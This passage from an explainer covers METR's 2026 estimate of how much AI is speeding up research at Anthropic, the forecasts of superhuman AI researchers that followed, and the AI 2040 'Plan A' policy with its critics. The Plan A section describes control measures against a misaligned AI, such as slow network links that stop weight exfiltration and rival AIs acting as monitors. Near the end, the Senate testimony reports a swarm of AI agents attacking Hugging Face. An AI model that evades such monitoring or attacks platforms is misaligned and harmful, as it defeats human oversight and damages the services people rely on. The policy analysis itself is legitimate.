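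The miss on uplift mattered more for the forecasts, because the whole scenario depends on AI's help with research. The group had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year only roughly matched what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Such a gap can be hard to see in an average that includes revenue and data centers. The gap also left the group poorly prepared for a report that estimated AI's contribution to research to be ahead of the scenario's forecast.

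### METR's report on Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up research there. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

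METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models gave 1.4x.

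METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI was still not making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

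Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. The benchmark estimate is public, but the 80% attribution depends heavily on METR's judgment.

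### The November forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published five days after METR's findings, estimated that the acceleration due to AI had reached 1.7x. METR's numbers give about the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. If the true acceleration is instead the 1.4x that METR found when it included other companies, the same calculation gives 1.3x.

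An acceleration of 1.7x was five months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a figure by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Some of the surprise came from better measurement, because the group had previously relied on surveys and guesses about work inside the companies.

A speed-up of this size in overall progress implies a much larger one for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger it must be for overall progress to double. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and only labor has increased, the effect is the square root of that increase, so labor must rise by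 2² to 3², or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, settled on roughly 10x. Anthropic's staff had informally reported 12x.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
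| Extend staff reports of labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use METR's estimate or information from Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute. The straight-line and automation estimates are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further speed-up from AI.

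The last row gives the earliest date and deserves the least weight. The group produced it by discarding every simulation run that did not match the new estimate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, this removed more than 96% of the runs, and those that remain may match the November estimate for the wrong reasons. Also requiring the runs to show a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026 produces a later date. The group looked for the cause of the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

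All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, which is why they called for a pause. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x. That would leave about 1.5x of METR's 1.9x for everything else.

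This is a serious objection to the 1.7x figure, but it matters less for forecasts that extend the recent pace, because those depend on whether the pace continues, whatever caused it. If Anthropic achieved part of that pace by moving chips from other uses, it cannot keep doing so indefinitely.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports, which came from informal Slack polls. He calculates that if AI really made researchers 7x faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true 4x gain would be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking and meetings.

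OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers only about 1.3x faster and overall progress 1.10x to 1.12x faster. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the survey measures only the gain since then, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. The survey is still a good reason to distrust the 12x figure, and Lifland and colleagues had warned that self-reports might be too high.

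Google DeepMind's recent models have caught up with its rivals' on public benchmarks, although its own figures on research automation look less like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI assistance does not yet determine which company leads. Public comparisons cannot settle whether this is true, because the companies may have stronger unreleased models.

METR's findings support the group's forecast for SAR much better than its forecast for TED-AI. METR studied AI research, where companies have plenty of data and many results are easy to check. An AI that is superhuman at that work might still need data from medicine, law or management that is slow and expensive to collect before it could match experts in those fields, and METR's findings provide no evidence either way.

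In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with the group mainly about the first step. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but expects SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI because it could be used to build better AI. Ege Erdil objected in 2025 that the need for experiments and data might weaken the feedback loop, an objection that applies to both steps. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early stall, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and a year is too short to test the loop all the way to superintelligence.

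Mowshowitz also thinks many people overreacted to METR after underreacting to what the companies had been saying for months. In April the AI Futures Project had noted that some company researchers expected automated research sooner than it did, but it had given those researchers' views only a little weight. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

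## AI 2040: Plan A and the project's influence on policy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, a way to avoid the outcomes it had described in AI 2027. In their announcement of the new scenario, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation and not a prediction. The scenario assumes that the US government makes wise decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests. *AI 2040* does offer a forecast of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

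### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan has four principles: avoid an explosion in AI research, make the research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. Dozens of companies around the world eventually reach the frontier.

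Training the most capable AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so the two governments check compliance by tracking chips. Scott Alexander explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for very large data centers, which are hard to hide. They then move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors can monitor the other's activity. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The first hardware would cost several billion dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

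The group estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the rest and uses them to build a dangerous military AI. It calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then. Better chips and algorithms also limit the time available, because they might eventually make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a few scattered machines.

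Under Plan A, companies have to publish their algorithms and research, and governments can negotiate a ban on any method that worries them. But companies do not publish the weights of their best models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's reasons: covert projects could use the weights to start their own takeoff, and terrorists could remove the safeguards against making biological weapons.

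The agreement begins with a temporary halt to all new training. Training then resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and use it to work on alignment. Until they can trust these AIs, researchers rely on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Network connections at the data centers are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

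Even during this "slowdown", the economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government supports everyone else with a dividend from the new wealth.

The group compares Plan A with four alternatives, which Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarizes.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down |
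| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead over China to slow down alone |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Seeks a complete shutdown of AI development |

The group is sympathetic to Plan S but thinks it could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, prefers Plan S because he expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

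### Would governments agree to it?

The authors think adoption is unlikely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually gave it a 3% to 15% chance, and the later interview with Rodriguez and Cox gives 5% to 20%. Friedman also reports their estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, and in the story it has to last for eleven. Their estimate implies that even if governments adopted Plan A, it would have only about an even chance of surviving intact until 2040.

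Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires. This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a test of American politics, though the scenario can still expose problems that would arise after adoption. In an Axios interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo answers that recommending "what would actually be good" is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen. Mowshowitz adds that the pandemic made possible policies that had seemed absurd a few months earlier.

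China may also refuse a deal. The scenario assumes that China is behind in AI and fears what will happen if the United States wins. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and may not believe that a lag of about eight months in AI threatens its future. Kokotajlo conceded in the comments that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Both governments would still have to be worried enough to sign at the same time. *Plan A by AI 2040* draws some hope from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which its author thinks came reasonably close to working. It also cites the long wait for an actual nuclear agreement as a reason for concern.

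Many critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure who is right and suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, since AI developers have passed many earlier red lines almost without pausing.

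Another objection is that scenarios about a race with China may encourage one. If officials keep reading that a race is the default, restraint can start to look naive. Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of Plan A for the group, challenged the race framing and expected AI to cause other kinds of disruption. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think and talk in these terms, and Mowshowitz agreed that they would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries. That is a reason to use the framing, but it doesn't settle whether the framing makes a race more likely. The group answers the objection better in its later proposals, where it asks the United States to slow down before China agrees to.

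### The threat to destroy computing power

During the pause, data centers keep growing. The group's figures imply that the world's AI computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, takeoff would therefore be 25 (5²) times as fast as without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, 625 (5⁴) times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

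The group's solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted messages. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can destroy its data centers, and both sides lose the computing power they have added since the deal.

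Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to respond. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would, in Plan A, discourage a country from punishing a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centers in return. To stop the violator from rebuilding quickly, the country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and lose its own. By then these would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country keeps an untouchable reserve equal to the computing power it had before the deal, so the exchange would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.

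*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI takeoff had begun. Countries might also use the threat in unrelated disputes, and the plan includes no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. Kokotajlo replied that even loosely structured bargaining, combined with public research, would be better than the present situation, and he invited better proposals. He may be right, but governments would still hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules.

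Larsen concedes much of Davidson's point in one of the plan's supplements. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen argues that building more data centers makes sense only if covert projects are a serious danger and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable existing data centers. The drawbacks are that smaller models may have to reason in ways that people cannot read, and that software improvements leak to covert projects more easily than chips do.

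### Open research, privacy and power

Publishing research could also make a breakdown more dangerous. Countries would know about powerful methods they had agreed not to use, and Davidson warns that a violator could adopt all of them at once. China would also have caught up on algorithms and would be in a stronger position if the race resumed. The group expects publication to discourage dangerous research, because a company would pay the full cost of a discovery but share the benefits with its competitors. It also thinks outsiders would find unsafe practices more easily. These benefits would not remove the risk from methods already published.

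Monitoring every large data center could also let governments watch what people do with AI. The plan reserves computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for services that keep no record of a user's conversations. Another 100 million would offer this protection only some of the time, and up to 100 billion would never offer it. If the world used all these allowances, only about one millionth of its AI computing power would have full protection. Ramez Naam, whose criticism Mowshowitz discusses, accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

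In the comments on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how it works. He said Plan A could still work with much more private use and without the ban on publishing weights. In the same discussion, one of the authors accepted that dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped defenses would prevent the worst outcomes.

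Thane, who had earlier questioned the group's track record, objected more broadly that governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could agree on the same plan without its privacy protections and keep the power for themselves. Kokotajlo answered that power shared among several governments, some of them democratic, is far less dangerous than power held by one dictator. He is right, but the protections would still be easy to drop. A country that breaks the rules on computing power risks losing its data centers, and the plan has no comparable penalty for one that spies on its citizens.

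### Slowing down in the United States first

Plan A begins with an international agreement, but in late July Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Around that time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, with tentative proposals for pacing development within the United States.

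| Option | Example of the rule | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI is very dangerous |
| Older models only | Only models at least nine months old can help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
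| Risk limit | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

The group suggests starting with the pause, then moving to the second or third option, and eventually adopting the risk limit. It thinks the risk limit would work best if governments could run it competently. A risk limit rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down.

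The proposed limit is still very high. In the group's example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, which regulation reduces to about 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%. But regulation should lengthen takeoff. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so keeping the total at 40% would require a tighter limit. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

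One objection to the United States acting alone is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Domestic rules could therefore delay AI development by about a year at most before China caught up. At the time, the authors disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively right away, but all supported trying moderate measures.

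On September 30, Kokotajlo presented a simpler version of Plan A to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) made two recommendations. The first was that AI companies be much more transparent about what happens inside them. A "swarm" of about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Kokotajlo said there had been several such swarms. METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on the premises. The second recommendation was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%, which would leave more for customers and safety research.

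The suggested share varies. The compute minimums leave 5% for other research, the Senate testimony gives 10%, and Rodriguez and Cox list 20% among the plan's incremental policies. The group has not settled on one number, so these figures are best read as examples of the size of the cut.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues went further and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They preferred an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China would probably be able to steal the method for training it.

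### Attention and influence

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered Plan A before its release, and Kokotajlo discussed it on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised Plan A's emphasis on transparency and wide access to AI but disagreed with other parts. Kokotajlo also had a chance to put specific proposals to legislators at the Senate hearing.

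None of these events is a law or government decision adopting the group's proposals. The vice president did not commit to the scenario's conclusions by reading it, nor did the subcommittee by inviting a witness. The employees' open letter came less than three weeks after Plan A and asked for something similar, but the timing alone cannot show that Plan A led to the letter. The letter clearly influenced the group, which wrote its domestic proposals in response.

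In the testimony, Kokotajlo also proposed a way to tell whether companies are really slowing down. If they are, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI should visibly fall below its earlier trend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all endorsed pacing by then, but Kokotajlo told the senators that they had not yet done it in any meaningful way.
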